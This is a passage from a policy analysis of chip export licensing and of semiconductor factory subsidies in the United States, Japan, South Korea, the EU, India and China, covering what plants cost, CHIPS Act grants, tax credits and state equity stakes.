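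Yearly licences limit that risk and give Washington more bargaining power, but they make it hard for the companies, which have done nothing wrong, to plan factories that run for decades. A licence for three or five years, with the same ban on upgrades, would keep most of Washington's control and remove much of the uncertainty.

The lists of designers and packagers favour companies that were already large. When BIS extended the deadline in April, it estimated that 20 more designers would gain approval and that this would take them 385 hours in total, or about 19 hours each. That seems low for documenting ownership, setting up record-keeping and certifying compliance. The work would be a much greater burden for a start-up with ten engineers than for NVIDIA. The delay probably hurts a start-up more than the paperwork does, because a foundry short of capacity has little reason to reserve wafers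 for a customer whose status may lapse in June.

So far the authorized category has protected most newcomers in allied countries. BIS said in 2025 that the eligible countries accounted for the vast majority of foundries' revenue. Newcomers' disadvantage will grow after 31 December, when new companies must apply and the 180-day limit begins to matter.

The harm to foundries and packagers is already visible in South Korea, where six of the 24 approved packagers are based. Smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the attestation routes that BIS has now narrowed, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean trade newspaper ETNews. Samsung's foundry may suffer more than TSMC from losing these designers because it has far fewer big customers. Singapore's designers also have grounds for complaint. Their government was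 among the first to sign the Pax Silica Declaration, yet eleven months later they face a stricter test than designers in Greece, which signed in June.

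## What the United States pays for new chip factories

SK hynix says it needs more output from Dalian to help pay for its proposed plants in New York. A chip factory costs much more in the United States than in Asia, and the federal government already covers part of the difference. It has offered grants and loans since 2022 and now gives companies a tax credit worth 35 percent of what they spend on a plant. Since August 2025 it has also taken shares in some of the companies it supports.

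### How much more an American plant costs

McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* compares the lifetime cost of the same factory in Taiwan, China, Germany and the United States. The factory makes 28-nanometre logic chips and processes 400,000 wafers a year.

| Cost | Share of lifetime cost in Taiwan | The United States compared with Taiwan | Effect on the gap |
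|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | About 35% | Similar prices | Small |
| Materials | 25% | Similar prices | Small |
| Construction | 10–15% | At least twice as much | 30–40% of the gap |
| Utilities | 10–15% | Power about 40% cheaper | Narrows it; without cheap power the gap would be 15% bigger |
| Labour | Under 10% | Higher wages, less output per hour | About half of the gap |
| Maintenance | Most of the rest | Higher, partly because of wages | Part of the remainder |

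If doubling the construction bill adds 10 to 15 percent to the lifetime cost, and that accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the cost gap, the American plant costs roughly 25 to 50 percent more per wafer. American projects also typically take more than 24 months from groundbreaking to first production, compared with 12 to 16 months in Taiwan and China, so the owner waits longer for income.

Cost estimates for TSMC's Arizona plants vary much more. TrendForce reported that TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told CNBC in July 2026 that construction there costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan. But TechInsights estimated in 2025 that processing a wafer costs less than 10 percent more in Arizona, according to TechPowerUp's *TSMC Arizona Operations Only 10% More Expensive Than Taiwanese Fab Operations* (2025).

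Both could be roughly right, because the building is a fairly small part of an advanced plant's cost and lasts much longer than the machines. Suppose a plant needs $12 billion of machines wherever it stands, and a building that costs $2 billion in Taiwan or $8 billion in Arizona. The Arizona plant then costs $20 billion instead of $14 billion, or 43 percent more. If the owner writes off the machines over five years and the building over 20, yearly depreciation at first is $2.8 billion instead of $2.5 billion, only 12 percent more. The owner still has to spend the extra $6 billion at the start.

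TSMC's accounts suggest that the gap is now wider than 10 percent. *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reports a gross margin of 67.7 percent, lowered by the company's overseas plants. TSMC expects those plants to reduce its margin by two to three percentage points in their early stages and by three to four points later. According to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), more than 90 percent of TSMC's capacity is in Taiwan. If the overseas plants bring in about a tenth of revenue, a company-wide loss of two to three points means that their margins are 20 to 30 points lower than in Taiwan. Part of that difference is the cost of starting up plants that sell little so far, and the figure includes plants outside the United States.

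The first Arizona plant nonetheless made a profit of NT$16.1 billion (about $514 million) in 2025, its first full year of volume production, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). TSMC's American business earned almost twice that in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce, though analysts expect depreciation on the next plants to reduce profits.

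Distance from suppliers also raises costs. Patel and colleagues found that most of TSMC's raw material suppliers had no plant in Arizona, while in Taiwan the company can get nearly anything it needs within an hour. In 2025 an outage at the Arizona plant's outside gas supplier sent impure gas into the factory and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. TSMC had similar trouble at its first American plant, founded in Washington State in 1996. Costs there took four years to settle down, and profit margins stayed 20 to 25 percent below those on the same products in Taiwan.

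Later plants at the same site should be cheaper. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) describes the often-quoted claim that an American plant costs 150 percent more as a rule of thumb for a first plant with an untrained workforce. But TSMC had already finished two buildings in Phoenix when Huang gave his figure, so construction savings seem to be coming slowly. Faster permits may help a little. Patel and colleagues say American permitting takes about twice as long as in Taiwan. On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed a law that shortens environmental reviews (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). McKinsey considers permits a minor cost because companies can do much of the paperwork while they build.

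### Why one grant does not pay for the next node

TSMC's first Arizona plant began volume production of 4-nanometre chips in late 2024, more than two years after its plants in Taiwan. The second is due to start making 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027, when 2-nanometre production in Taiwan will be well established. According to McKinsey, this delay is expensive because the first plants on a node can sell at high prices before other plants can make the chips and prices fall. A plant that opens late misses those high prices and competes with older plants, whose costs are lower because they make fewer faulty chips and have paid off many of their machines.

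A subsidy can make up for that once, but in the example above, a company that constructed a new building for the next node would face the same $6 billion difference again. Most of the engineers who develop each process are also in Taiwan, and a grant for the last plant gives the company no reason to build the next one outside Taiwan.

The government promised TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants for three plants costing $65 billion, or about 10 percent of the cost. TSMC's American plan has since grown to $265 billion, with ten fabrication plants, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. Because the grant is fixed, it now covers about 2.5 percent of the planned investment.

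### Grants and loans under the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 set aside $39 billion for companies that build, expand or modernize chip factories in the United States. The Commerce Department could use up to $6 billion of this to back as much as $75 billion in loans and guarantees.

A company first submitted its plans, and the department signed a preliminary agreement if it approved of them. The department then checked the company's finances and proposals before making a final award. It pays the money in stages as the company reaches agreed milestones, so the company has to spend first. Applicants also had to show that their state or city was contributing, and those asking for more than $150 million needed a childcare plan for their workers.

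By January 2025 the Commerce Department had promised 19 companies $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans for 40 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). About 59 percent of the grant money was for the newest logic chips and 20 percent for the newest memory.

| Company | Grants, up to | Loans, up to | Main sites |
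|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion, since exchanged for shares | – | Arizona, Ohio, Oregon, New Mexico |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | $5 billion | Arizona |
| Micron | $6.4 billion | – | New York, Idaho |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | – | Texas |
| Texas Instruments | $1.6 billion | – | Texas, Utah |
| GlobalFoundries | $1.6 billion | – | New York, Vermont |
| SK hynix | $0.46 billion | $0.5 billion | Indiana (HBM packaging) |
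| Amkor | $0.4 billion | – | Arizona (packaging) |

Commerce was slow to award the money, making its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the law passed. Samsung and TSMC both postponed plants while they waited, and TSMC cited uncertainty about the money as one reason. Another 12 companies signed preliminary agreements together worth about $1.6 billion, nearly half of it for Wolfspeed, which makes silicon carbide chips. As of June 2026, there was no public record that any of the 12 had received a final award.

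The Trump administration thinks the grants were too generous. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate in June 2025 that "4% or less" of a project's value would be more appropriate. Only two of the 40 projects had received 5 percent or less of their value. TSMC and Micron brought their grants below 4 percent of their planned investment by promising to invest more, and Micron received another $275 million. Samsung's grant is still close to 13 percent of its planned investment in Texas. The administration has not publicly cut any award.

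### The ten-year limit on expanding in China

A company that accepts a CHIPS Act award may not materially expand its chip production in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. A 2023 Commerce Department rule set the thresholds and measures capacity in wafers. A company may not add space or production lines that raise an existing advanced plant's capacity by more than 5 percent. The limit is 10 percent for older "legacy" chips, which include logic at 28 nanometres and above. A company may build a new legacy plant in China only if at least 85 percent of its output goes into products used there.

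A company that breaks the limit may have to repay the whole award. The tax credit has a similar condition for ten years after each plant or machine comes into service, and a company that breaks it can lose the whole credit.

The rule is based on the number of wafers a plant processes, so a plant in China could move from 128-layer to 256-layer NAND without breaching it, as long as it processed no more wafers than before. Its owner would still need American export licences for the machines.

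SK hynix's proposal for Dalian could fall on either side of this line, since the company wants to make both more chips and more advanced ones there. Its Indiana award is less than $1 billion, but it may spend $45 billion in New York. If all of that spending earned the 35 percent credit, SK hynix would receive nearly $16 billion. It could have to repay that money if it added many wafers in Dalian after the New York plants opened, even if BIS granted the export licence. The subsidies therefore discourage expansion in Dalian more than the grant alone would.

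### The tax credit

Any company that builds a qualifying plant for chips or chipmaking machines can claim the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit without competing for it. If the company owes too little tax to use the credit, the government pays it in cash. The CHIPS Act set the rate at 25 percent. A 2025 law raised it to 35 percent for property that comes into service after 31 December 2025 but kept the end-of-2026 deadline for starting construction, as Thomson Reuters' *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension expansion* explains.

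On a plant with $20 billion of eligible costs, which exclude land and office space, the credit is worth $5 billion at the old 25 percent rate and $7 billion at the new 35 percent rate. If $8 billion of the plant came into service in 2025 and the other $12 billion in 2026, the company would get $2 billion for the first part and $4.2 billion for the second, or $6.2 billion in all.

The company must also subtract the credit from the costs it can deduct from later profits. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, a $7 billion credit adds about $1.5 billion to its later taxes, so the net gain is around $5.5 billion. That nearly covers the extra $6 billion for the building in the Arizona example, but it does not cover the higher wages, which continue for as long as the plant runs.

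A plant qualifies if, by the end of December 2026, the company has started significant physical work or spent at least 5 percent of the cost, which would be $1 billion here. The plant can then come into service up to ten years later. So a company with firm plans has a strong reason to break ground this month. TSMC held a ceremony for the fifth phase of its Arizona site on 4 December, though it says it is expanding because of customer demand.

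For most recipients, the credit is now larger than the grants. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants the credit to expire, reviewed company filings up to November 2026 and found that 19 companies had reported a total of $14.7 billion in credits, including $9.9 billion reported by Intel. In 2025 Intel recorded $5.4 billion in credits and $769 million in CHIPS grants.

Nobody knows what the credit will cost, because Congress set no limit. Congress's official forecasters first estimated $24.3 billion through 2031. Cato calculates that official figures now imply more than $70 billion, even if the credit expires on schedule. Based on announced investments, the campaign group CHIPS Communities United estimates $205.6 billion, a number Cato considers too high. Cato uses both figures to estimate that a permanent credit would cost $125 billion to $325 billion over ten years.

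TSMC's plans alone make the lower numbers look doubtful. If the whole $265 billion qualified at 35 percent, its credit would be about $93 billion. The actual credit will be smaller because some of the money is for research and land, the first plant earned the lower rate, and phases that start after the deadline get nothing unless Congress acts. But even half of that $93 billion would be a large share of the official total for all companies.

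### Shares instead of grants

In August 2025 the government agreed to take 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel had already been due to receive. Of this, $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of Intel's CHIPS award and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to secure chips for the military. The government got no extra shares for the part of the award it had already paid, about $2.2 billion.

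The United States bought its Intel shares at $20.47 each, when the market price was nearly $25. Intel received the $5.7 billion in CHIPS money quickly and no longer has to meet the construction and production milestones in its original award. It must still earn the Secure Enclave money under that programme's terms, and it remains barred from spending the CHIPS money on dividends or share buybacks and from expanding in certain countries.

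The U.S. government is Intel's largest shareholder, but it has no seat on the board and no special access to information. It has also agreed to vote with the board in most shareholder votes.

One term of the government's deal with Intel bears on where chips are made. If Intel owns less than 51 percent of its foundry business, the government can buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share. If the shares were trading at $50, the government could pay about $4.8 billion for shares worth $12 billion, and the other shareholders would bear the difference. Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant to discourage the company from selling its factories.

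The deal gives the Commerce Department less leverage over whether Intel builds a particular factory. Under the original award, the department could hold back money if Intel fell behind. Intel had already moved the opening of its Ohio plant from 2026 to 2030, and in July 2025 it warned that it might cancel the plant if it could not find enough customers. Intel is still building in Ohio, but the department no longer has a payment to withhold if Intel stops.

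The legal position is also uncertain. The CHIPS Act provides for grants, loans and guarantees but does not mention buying shares, and Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could undo the arrangement. Shareholders can also object that Intel gave up about a tenth of the company for money it could have earned by meeting its milestones, though it was far from certain to meet them.

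GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had not taken a stake in it, but in 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to take about 4 percent, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting. The department also amended the company's award, without increasing it, to put up to $955 million into chips that move data with light, silicon-germanium chips and advanced packaging. GlobalFoundries agreed to invest $5 billion in New York and Vermont. Its packaging work includes the first American source of silicon interposers, the layers of fine wiring that join processors to memory. Separately, Japan is to finance two new plants that the company will run in New York.

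In July 2026 the department also signed letters of intent with seven smaller companies for up to $874 million in research awards. GlobalFoundries could get up to $300 million for optical connections, Kepler up to $245 million for AI memory and Multibeam up to $140 million for equipment that joins chips. Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, welcomed the awards because they focus on bottlenecks and avoid permanent state ownership. The claim about ownership is harder to defend now that the government is taking shares in the largest recipient.

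Unlike grants, shares give taxpayers a return if a company does well. The economists Bilge Erten, Joseph Stiglitz and Eric Verhoogen suggest that loans combined with options to buy shares later might do this better, with fewer of the problems of government ownership. They also point out that Washington demanded shares from Intel and not from other recipients. A company deciding whether to accept an award cannot be sure what the government will ask for afterwards.

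### Whether companies would have built anyway

Cato's main argument against extending the credit is that most of it rewards companies for plants they would have built anyway. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020. Intel broke ground in Arizona in September 2021, and Samsung and Texas Instruments announced plants in Texas that November, all before the law passed. Spending on building computer, electronic and electrical factories rose from an annual rate of $7 billion in early 2021 to $45 billion in August 2022, the month the bill became law. Cato also cites a study by Jack Salmon, which found that 65 percent of the grant money he could match to projects went to those announced before the law.

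Companies could see the subsidies coming, so factories announced before the CHIPS Act passed may still have depended on them. The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill in June 2021 by 68 votes to 32. Cato replies that a company expecting the tax credit should have waited, because the credit excluded spending before the law took effect. But a factory's machines are its most expensive items and arrive last, so a company that started its building in 2021 could still claim the credit on most of the cost. Companies can also announce a factory before committing to build it. GlobalFoundries chose its site for a second New York plant in 2021, and local media reported that it was waiting for the CHIPS Act before submitting construction plans.

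*Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2026) estimates the law's effect on jobs by comparing 149 counties that already had chip facilities with counties that had other high-tech industry, before and after the Senate vote of June 2021. Chip employment rose by about 110 more jobs per county in the first group. In a second comparison, between 83 counties with chip factories and counties with only other kinds of chip facility, the difference was about 180 jobs per county. Across all the counties in each group, these gains total roughly 16,400 and 14,900 jobs, or about 12 percent more than before.

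The paper also estimated 15,000 to 30,000 jobs in related work, revised down from 28,000 to 35,000 in its December 2025 version. The clearest gains were in construction, and many of those jobs will end when the plants are finished. In 2021, the industry had forecast 42,000 new jobs in chipmaking itself.

The direct jobs all appeared between mid-2021 and the autumn of 2022, before the Commerce Department had paid out any grants. Erten and colleagues think companies hired early because they expected the law, and a rise in chip companies' share prices around the key votes supports this explanation. Their method cannot easily separate the effect of this expectation from other things that affected chip companies at the same time, especially the worldwide chip shortage.

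Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, an economist who commented on the published version, noted that the comparison counties had almost no chip jobs, never more than 3,000 in total, so they could hardly show what would have happened to chip employment without the law. The result is essentially the growth in the chip counties themselves. Chip employment in Germany also rose from the spring of 2021 through 2022, once he removed jumps caused by changes in how officials classify factories. If he was right to remove them, at least some of the American growth would probably have happened without the CHIPS Act. American chip employment rose from about 185,000 before the bill to 203,000 after the law passed, then began to fall in late 2024. NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* puts it at about 190,000 by early 2025, so most of the gain had gone.

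Supporters of the credit mostly make arguments about cost. The Senate Finance Committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat say in *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit* that letting the credit lapse would make American plants more expensive and investment harder to win. Industry associations asked Congress to extend and expand it in the *AMIC Multiassociation Letter* (2026). Members of SEMI warned of a "planning cliff", according to the trade site I-Connect007. They also want the credit to cover materials, chemicals and design software, which it now excludes. Congress had not extended the credit by early December, though a year-end tax bill might.

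The cost argument is correct, but it does not rebut Cato's, because a subsidy can lower a company's costs without changing where it builds. The government's cost for each plant gained depends on how many of those decisions the subsidy changes. If the credit pays $7 billion for each $20 billion plant and every plant would otherwise have gone abroad, the government pays $7 billion per plant gained. If only one plant in three would have gone abroad, it pays $21 billion per plant gained, more than the plant costs.

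Demand clearly has a large effect on when companies build. Intel received the largest grant and still delayed its Ohio plant for lack of customers, while TSMC brought forward its second Arizona plant because customers wanted more AI chips. But new plants in Taiwan could have supplied those chips, and TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said the company went to Arizona "at the urging of the U.S. government". Chodorow-Reich suggests that the 2021 shortage made companies build somewhere and the promise of subsidies made some of them build in the United States. The same is probably true of the AI boom. Without the credit, the extra capacity would still exist, but more of it would be in Asia, where a company would save about $6 billion on a plant like the one in the example. Washington has since added the threat of tariffs, so it will be hard to tell whether subsidies or tariffs persuaded companies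 that commit to American plants from now on.

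## What Japan, South Korea, Europe and India pay for new chip factories

Several companies that the United States subsidizes also receive public money elsewhere. TSMC is building in Arizona, Japan and Germany, Micron has plants in Japan and India, and Samsung and SK hynix keep their largest factories at home in South Korea. Governments report their spending in different ways, so an announced total may be money already paid, an upper limit or only a plan.

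| Programme | Public money committed | How it pays | Share of project cost | Main condition | What the state owns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, factory fund | ¥2.17 trillion ($14 billion) | After the company has spent; ¥831 billion by March 2026 | Up to half | Ten years of production | Nothing |
| Japan, Rapidus | ¥2.6 trillion ($17 billion) | Yearly research money, plus share purchases | Nearly all so far | Yearly review by outside experts | 11.5% of votes, a veto, and machines |
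| South Korea | Tax credit without a ceiling; ₩33 trillion package, mostly loans | When the company owes tax, or as loans | 20% for large companies | Investment in listed technologies | Nothing |
| Germany, Dresden plant | €5 billion | In stages | About half | Priority orders in a shortage | Nothing, but a share of unexpected profit |
| India | $10 billion, then $13.5 billion | Alongside the company's own spending | Half at first, now 25–40% | Approval of each project | Nothing |

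### TSMC in Kumamoto

Japan has supported seven factory plans by TSMC, Micron and the memory maker Kioxia through one fund since 2022. The industry ministry, METI, sets a maximum grant for each and requires at least ten years of production. For the memory plants, the maximum is about a third of the investment. NEDO, the state agency that runs the fund, pays only after a company has reported its costs, so it had paid out less than 40 percent of the money by March 2026.

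TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, shipped its first chips in December 2024. Japan offered up to 476 billion yen towards the plant, which cost about $8.6 billion. TSMC planned to process 55,000 wafers a month at nodes from 28 to 12 nanometres. In October 2026 METI let TSMC drop the 12- to 16-nanometre chips and lower the target to 45,000 wafers, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). The ten-year condition keeps the factory in Kumamoto, but it did not prevent TSMC from dropping the most advanced chips in the original plan.

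TSMC first planned to process 48,000 wafers a month at its second plant, mostly at 6 to 12 nanometres, with a grant of up to 732 billion yen. It will now make 3-nanometre chips there, the first in Japan, starting in December 2028 with 6,000 wafers a month. The new grant is 645.1 billion yen, or 38 percent of the 1.70 trillion yen investment, according to the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos, which cites the Kyodo news agency (*TSMC Bakal Produksi Cip 3 Nanometer di Kumamoto, Jepang Siapkan Subsidi*, 2026).

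Japan is therefore paying nearly as much as before for an eighth of the wafers. Each wafer will be worth far more, and the first phase presumably includes a building with room for more machines. But carmakers and factory-equipment makers, which buy most of the first plant's chips, have little use for 3-nanometre ones. TSMC changed the plan because of demand for AI chips, much of which comes from American companies.

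### Rapidus

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips on the northern island of Hokkaido, using technology from IBM. The company had never made a chip for sale and was trying to skip every node that TSMC had learned from.

Reported state support for Rapidus ranges from $15 billion to about 3 trillion yen, but the figures seem consistent. By April 2026 the government had approved about 2.35 trillion yen for research, which is the $15 billion in Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026). Adding the government's first share purchase, for 100 billion yen, gives the 2.454 trillion yen in Adnkronos' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026). A second purchase in June, for 150 billion yen, raised the total to the 2.6 trillion yen in TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資*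 (2026). The 3 trillion yen reported in December probably includes about 300 billion yen of research money planned for 2027.

Private investors have put in much less. In February 2026, 32 companies bought shares for 167.6 billion yen, about 6 percent of the money committed so far. METI's June 2026 progress report shows Rapidus is seeking around 1 trillion yen from private shareholders and more than 2 trillion yen in private loans. To make banks more willing to lend, the ministry wants to buy another 400 billion yen of shares by fiscal 2029, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt to Invest 400 B. Yen More in Rapidus* (2026). It is also considering guaranteeing 550 billion yen of loans.

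The state has deliberately kept its voting power in Rapidus below its share of the capital. It has supplied about 60 percent of the money from share sales this year but normally has only 11.5 percent of the votes, because most of its shares carry none. According to METI's April 2026 committee papers, it can convert these into voting shares if Rapidus is likely to become insolvent, loses its top managers for a long period, commits fraud or seriously breaks its contracts, and talks have not solved the problem. The state would then hold up to 60 percent of the votes, according to the Thai newspaper The Nation. It also has a "golden share", which lets it veto major decisions such as a foreign takeover. Machines bought with research money belong to the state until it exchanges them for more shares.

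Japan's stake in Rapidus gives the government more power and carries more risk than the American stake in Intel. Intel has products, customers and other shareholders. Rapidus has almost no income, so it would probably have to stop work if the state stopped funding it before production began.

Customers are harder to find than money. Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, said in February that the company was talking to more than 60 companies, mostly foreign, and expected some of them to make announcements late in 2026. In October it named 17 partners, including Synopsys, to help customers design chips. Nori Chiou of the investment firm White Oak Capital told Reuters that the biggest question was still "who will actually fill the fab". An executive at one potential customer said the company could not move all its orders to Rapidus, because it could not go back to TSMC if the move failed.

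The market probably has room for a small rival to TSMC. Akira Minamikawa of the research firm Omdia thinks many customers cannot get capacity from TSMC because their orders are small. But these customers need a process they can trust as much as larger ones do, and their orders would not give Rapidus the volume that helps a foundry learn quickly.

On 3 December Rapidus delayed production of some chips until the year ending March 2029 or later, though it still plans to make others in the year ending March 2028, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips* (2026). The company says potential customers have raised their requirements. 聯合新聞網's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年* cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei as reporting that the delayed chips are the high-performance ones for AI, from which Rapidus expected its largest orders. The first chips, for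 uses such as cars and robots, will come in small volumes. The delay threatens Rapidus's plans to earn more cash than its operations use by fiscal 2029 and to list its shares in 2031. TSMC was already supplying 2-nanometre chips to Apple in the summer of 2026.

### South Korea

South Korea mostly subsidizes companies that are already there. Since 2025, large companies have been able to deduct 20 percent of their spending on chip plants from their tax bills, up from 15 percent, and small companies can deduct 30 percent. In April 2025 the government raised a support package from 26 trillion to 33 trillion won (about $23 billion). Most of the package is low-interest loans, but it also covers 70 percent of the cost of burying power lines to the chip clusters at Yongin and Pyeongtaek. A separate 150 trillion won fund for strategic industries can lend to chipmakers or invest in their projects.

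On a plant costing 20 trillion won, the Korean credit is worth 4 trillion and the American one would be worth 7 trillion. The American credit is also paid in cash if the company owes no tax, while a Korean company has to carry the unused part forward to later years. This difference matters because chipmakers' profits swing widely. Samsung Electronics' main Korean company made an operating loss in 2023 and paid no corporate tax for that year, so it could not use the credit when it was shortest of money.

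Critics in South Korea see the credit as a gift to two very profitable companies, Samsung and SK hynix, and that is hard to dispute in 2026, with memory prices high. The case for the credit depends on whether the companies would build abroad without it. Building in Korea is cheaper for them than building in the United States, their engineers live in Korea, and the law on national core technologies makes it harder to move their newest processes abroad. A modest credit is therefore probably enough to keep most of their production at home. Power and water for the new clusters may limit expansion more than tax does.

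### Europe's first Chips Act

The European Chips Act of 2023 set a target of 20 percent of world chip production by 2030. It brought little new EU money. Its main effect on factories was to let member states subsidize a plant if it was "first of a kind", meaning Europe had nothing equivalent, and if the European Commission approved the aid.

In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, judged that the EU was very unlikely to reach its 20 percent target and cited a projection of 11.7 percent for 2030. The Commission controlled only about 5 percent of the €86 billion the act was expected to bring in by then. The EU's share rose from 8.9 percent in 2021 to 10.5 percent in 2025, according to Alliancy's *Le Chips Act 2.0 veut relancer une ambition européenne*. At that pace it would reach about 12.5 percent in 2030, slightly above the projection but far below the target.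 The target was always difficult because other regions were expanding too, so the EU's share could stay flat even if its output grew quickly.

TSMC's plant in Dresden is the act's largest success so far. It will cost more than €10 billion, of which Germany is paying €5 billion, and it should start production by the end of 2027. TSMC owns 70 percent, and the European chip companies Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10 percent each. When the Commission approved the aid in August 2024, the joint venture agreed to put European orders first in a supply crisis and to share profits above the expected level with Germany. The plant will make chips for cars and industry at 28 to 12 nanometres, not at the smaller nodes that AI processors use.

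Intel announced two factories in Magdeburg for €30 billion, and Germany promised €9.9 billion, about a third. Intel postponed the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, together with a packaging plant in Poland. Germany had not paid the grant, so it lost time but little money. Intel was short of cash and foundry orders, and even with the subsidy it had to find the remaining €20 billion. Aid worked better in Dresden, where three of the new chip plant's likely customers are also part-owners.

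### The Chips Act 2.0

The Commission proposed a replacement for the Chips Act on 3 June 2026. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) describes the original act as focusing too much on giant factories and too little on design, packaging, materials and demand from European industry. It also puts the EU's share of production below 10 percent, a little lower than Alliancy's figure.

The new proposal is meant to create buyers by letting public bodies consider the origin of chips when they purchase equipment for critical infrastructure. Bidders would have to describe their suppliers. The EU consumed about €55 billion of chips in 2024 and imported 78 percent of them, so the proposal could shift a good deal of demand if public bodies used this option. But they could claim an exemption if there was no alternative or the cost was disproportionate, and Alliancy expects many to do so.

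The proposal would also give "strategic projects" faster permits and let the Commission ask companies for information about their supply chains at any time, which the first act allowed only in a crisis. According to the industry association SEMI Europe, quoted in LINK Magazine, the proposal widens the first-of-a-kind category, so member states could subsidize more kinds of plant.

Funding for the proposal is not settled. The Commission still had to discuss financing with member states and the European Investment Bank, according to Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026). According to European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), the bill went to the Parliament's industry committee, and the Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before it can become law. A company choosing a site this winter therefore cannot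 count on funding from it.

### India

India approved its first chip programme in December 2021 with 760 billion rupees, then about $10 billion. The central government offered to pay half of a project's cost, and state governments often added more. For Micron's $2.75 billion packaging plant in Gujarat, the central government pays 50 percent and the state 20 percent, which leaves Micron to pay $825 million. No other ally described here has paid such a large share of a foreign company's plant.

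In July 2026 India's cabinet approved a second programme of 1.275 trillion rupees, about $13.5 billion. It pays a smaller share of each project's capital cost than the half India paid before: 40 percent for a silicon wafer factory, 35 percent for other factories and advanced packaging, and 25 percent for ordinary packaging, according to a legal note on Mondaq.

By then India had approved 12 plants with a combined investment of 1.64 trillion rupees, about $17 billion. Nine are for packaging, and one is a silicon wafer factory. Prokerala's *Centre approves 'Semicon 2.0' with Rs 1,27,500 crore outlay* (2026) reports that three companies had started commercial production: Micron, Kaynes and CG Semi. All three package chips from wafers made elsewhere. The silicon factory, which the Tata group is building with a Taiwanese partner, will make 28-nanometre and older chips. India's money has so far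 brought in some assembly but no advanced fabrication, a sensible start for a country with few experienced process engineers.

### China's state fund

The Chinese government has set up three national chip funds, with 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, for a total of 687 billion yuan (about $95 billion). The funds buy shares in chip companies instead of giving grants. Provincial governments and state banks add their own money, so the true total is larger and much harder to establish.

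Japan's plan is not so far behind China's. In 2024 it promised at least 10 trillion yen (about $64 billion) of public support for chips and AI over seven years, although METI's April papers show that budgets had supplied only 3.3 trillion by then, part of it for AI. The main difference is that China spends on dozens of its own companies, some of which have failed, and must pay for them to learn processes that TSMC already knows. China's rivals can buy a working process by attracting TSMC or Samsung, but they have to outbid each other for it.

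### Allies bidding for the same companies

Three countries have offered Micron subsidies totaling nearly $13 billion before tax credits. The United States has promised about $6.4 billion in grants, Japan up to 713.5 billion yen ($4.5 billion) for three plans in Hiroshima, and India's central and state governments about $1.9 billion. The plants do different work, so the countries were not bidding for the same factory, but all the plants draw on Micron's managers and capital.

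Suppose a chipmaker will build one $10 billion plant in either of two allied countries, and each government is willing to pay up to $4 billion. They will outbid each other until the subsidy is close to $4 billion. If they had agreed to cap aid at 25 percent of the plant's cost, one of them would have got the same plant for $2.5 billion. The extra subsidy of nearly $1.5 billion goes to the company's shareholders, and the allies get no more chips for it.

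That holds only if the plant was going to an ally anyway. If the company would otherwise have built in Taiwan, the higher offer may persuade it to build in an allied country instead. Every ally then gains from the extra supply outside Taiwan while only one pays, so governments would tend to offer too little. Both situations probably occur. But engineers who can start up a leading factory are scarce, so speeding up one site can slow another. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC was delaying its second Kumamoto plant to put more money into the United States, though TSMC had blamed local traffic for an earlier delay.

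METI's April papers list other countries' large industrial policies among the risks to Japan's own investments. Only the European Union has binding rules against subsidy competition, and they apply only among its members. The Commission must approve large grants and checks that they do not exceed what a project needs. Its review of the Dresden project led to the profit-sharing condition, so the rules changed the terms of that deal, but not the factory's location.

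Allies have promised each other only to share information. In December 2022 the United States and the EU set up an early-warning system for chip shortages and agreed to tell each other about subsidies, partly to avoid a subsidy race. In 2024 they extended both arrangements for three years. The EU and Japan signed a similar memorandum in 2023. It is hard to find a case in which a government lowered an offer as a result. The warning systems also did not protect Europe's carmakers from the Nexperia shortage. The Chips Act 2.0 would add a platform where companies could monitor supply in close to real time.

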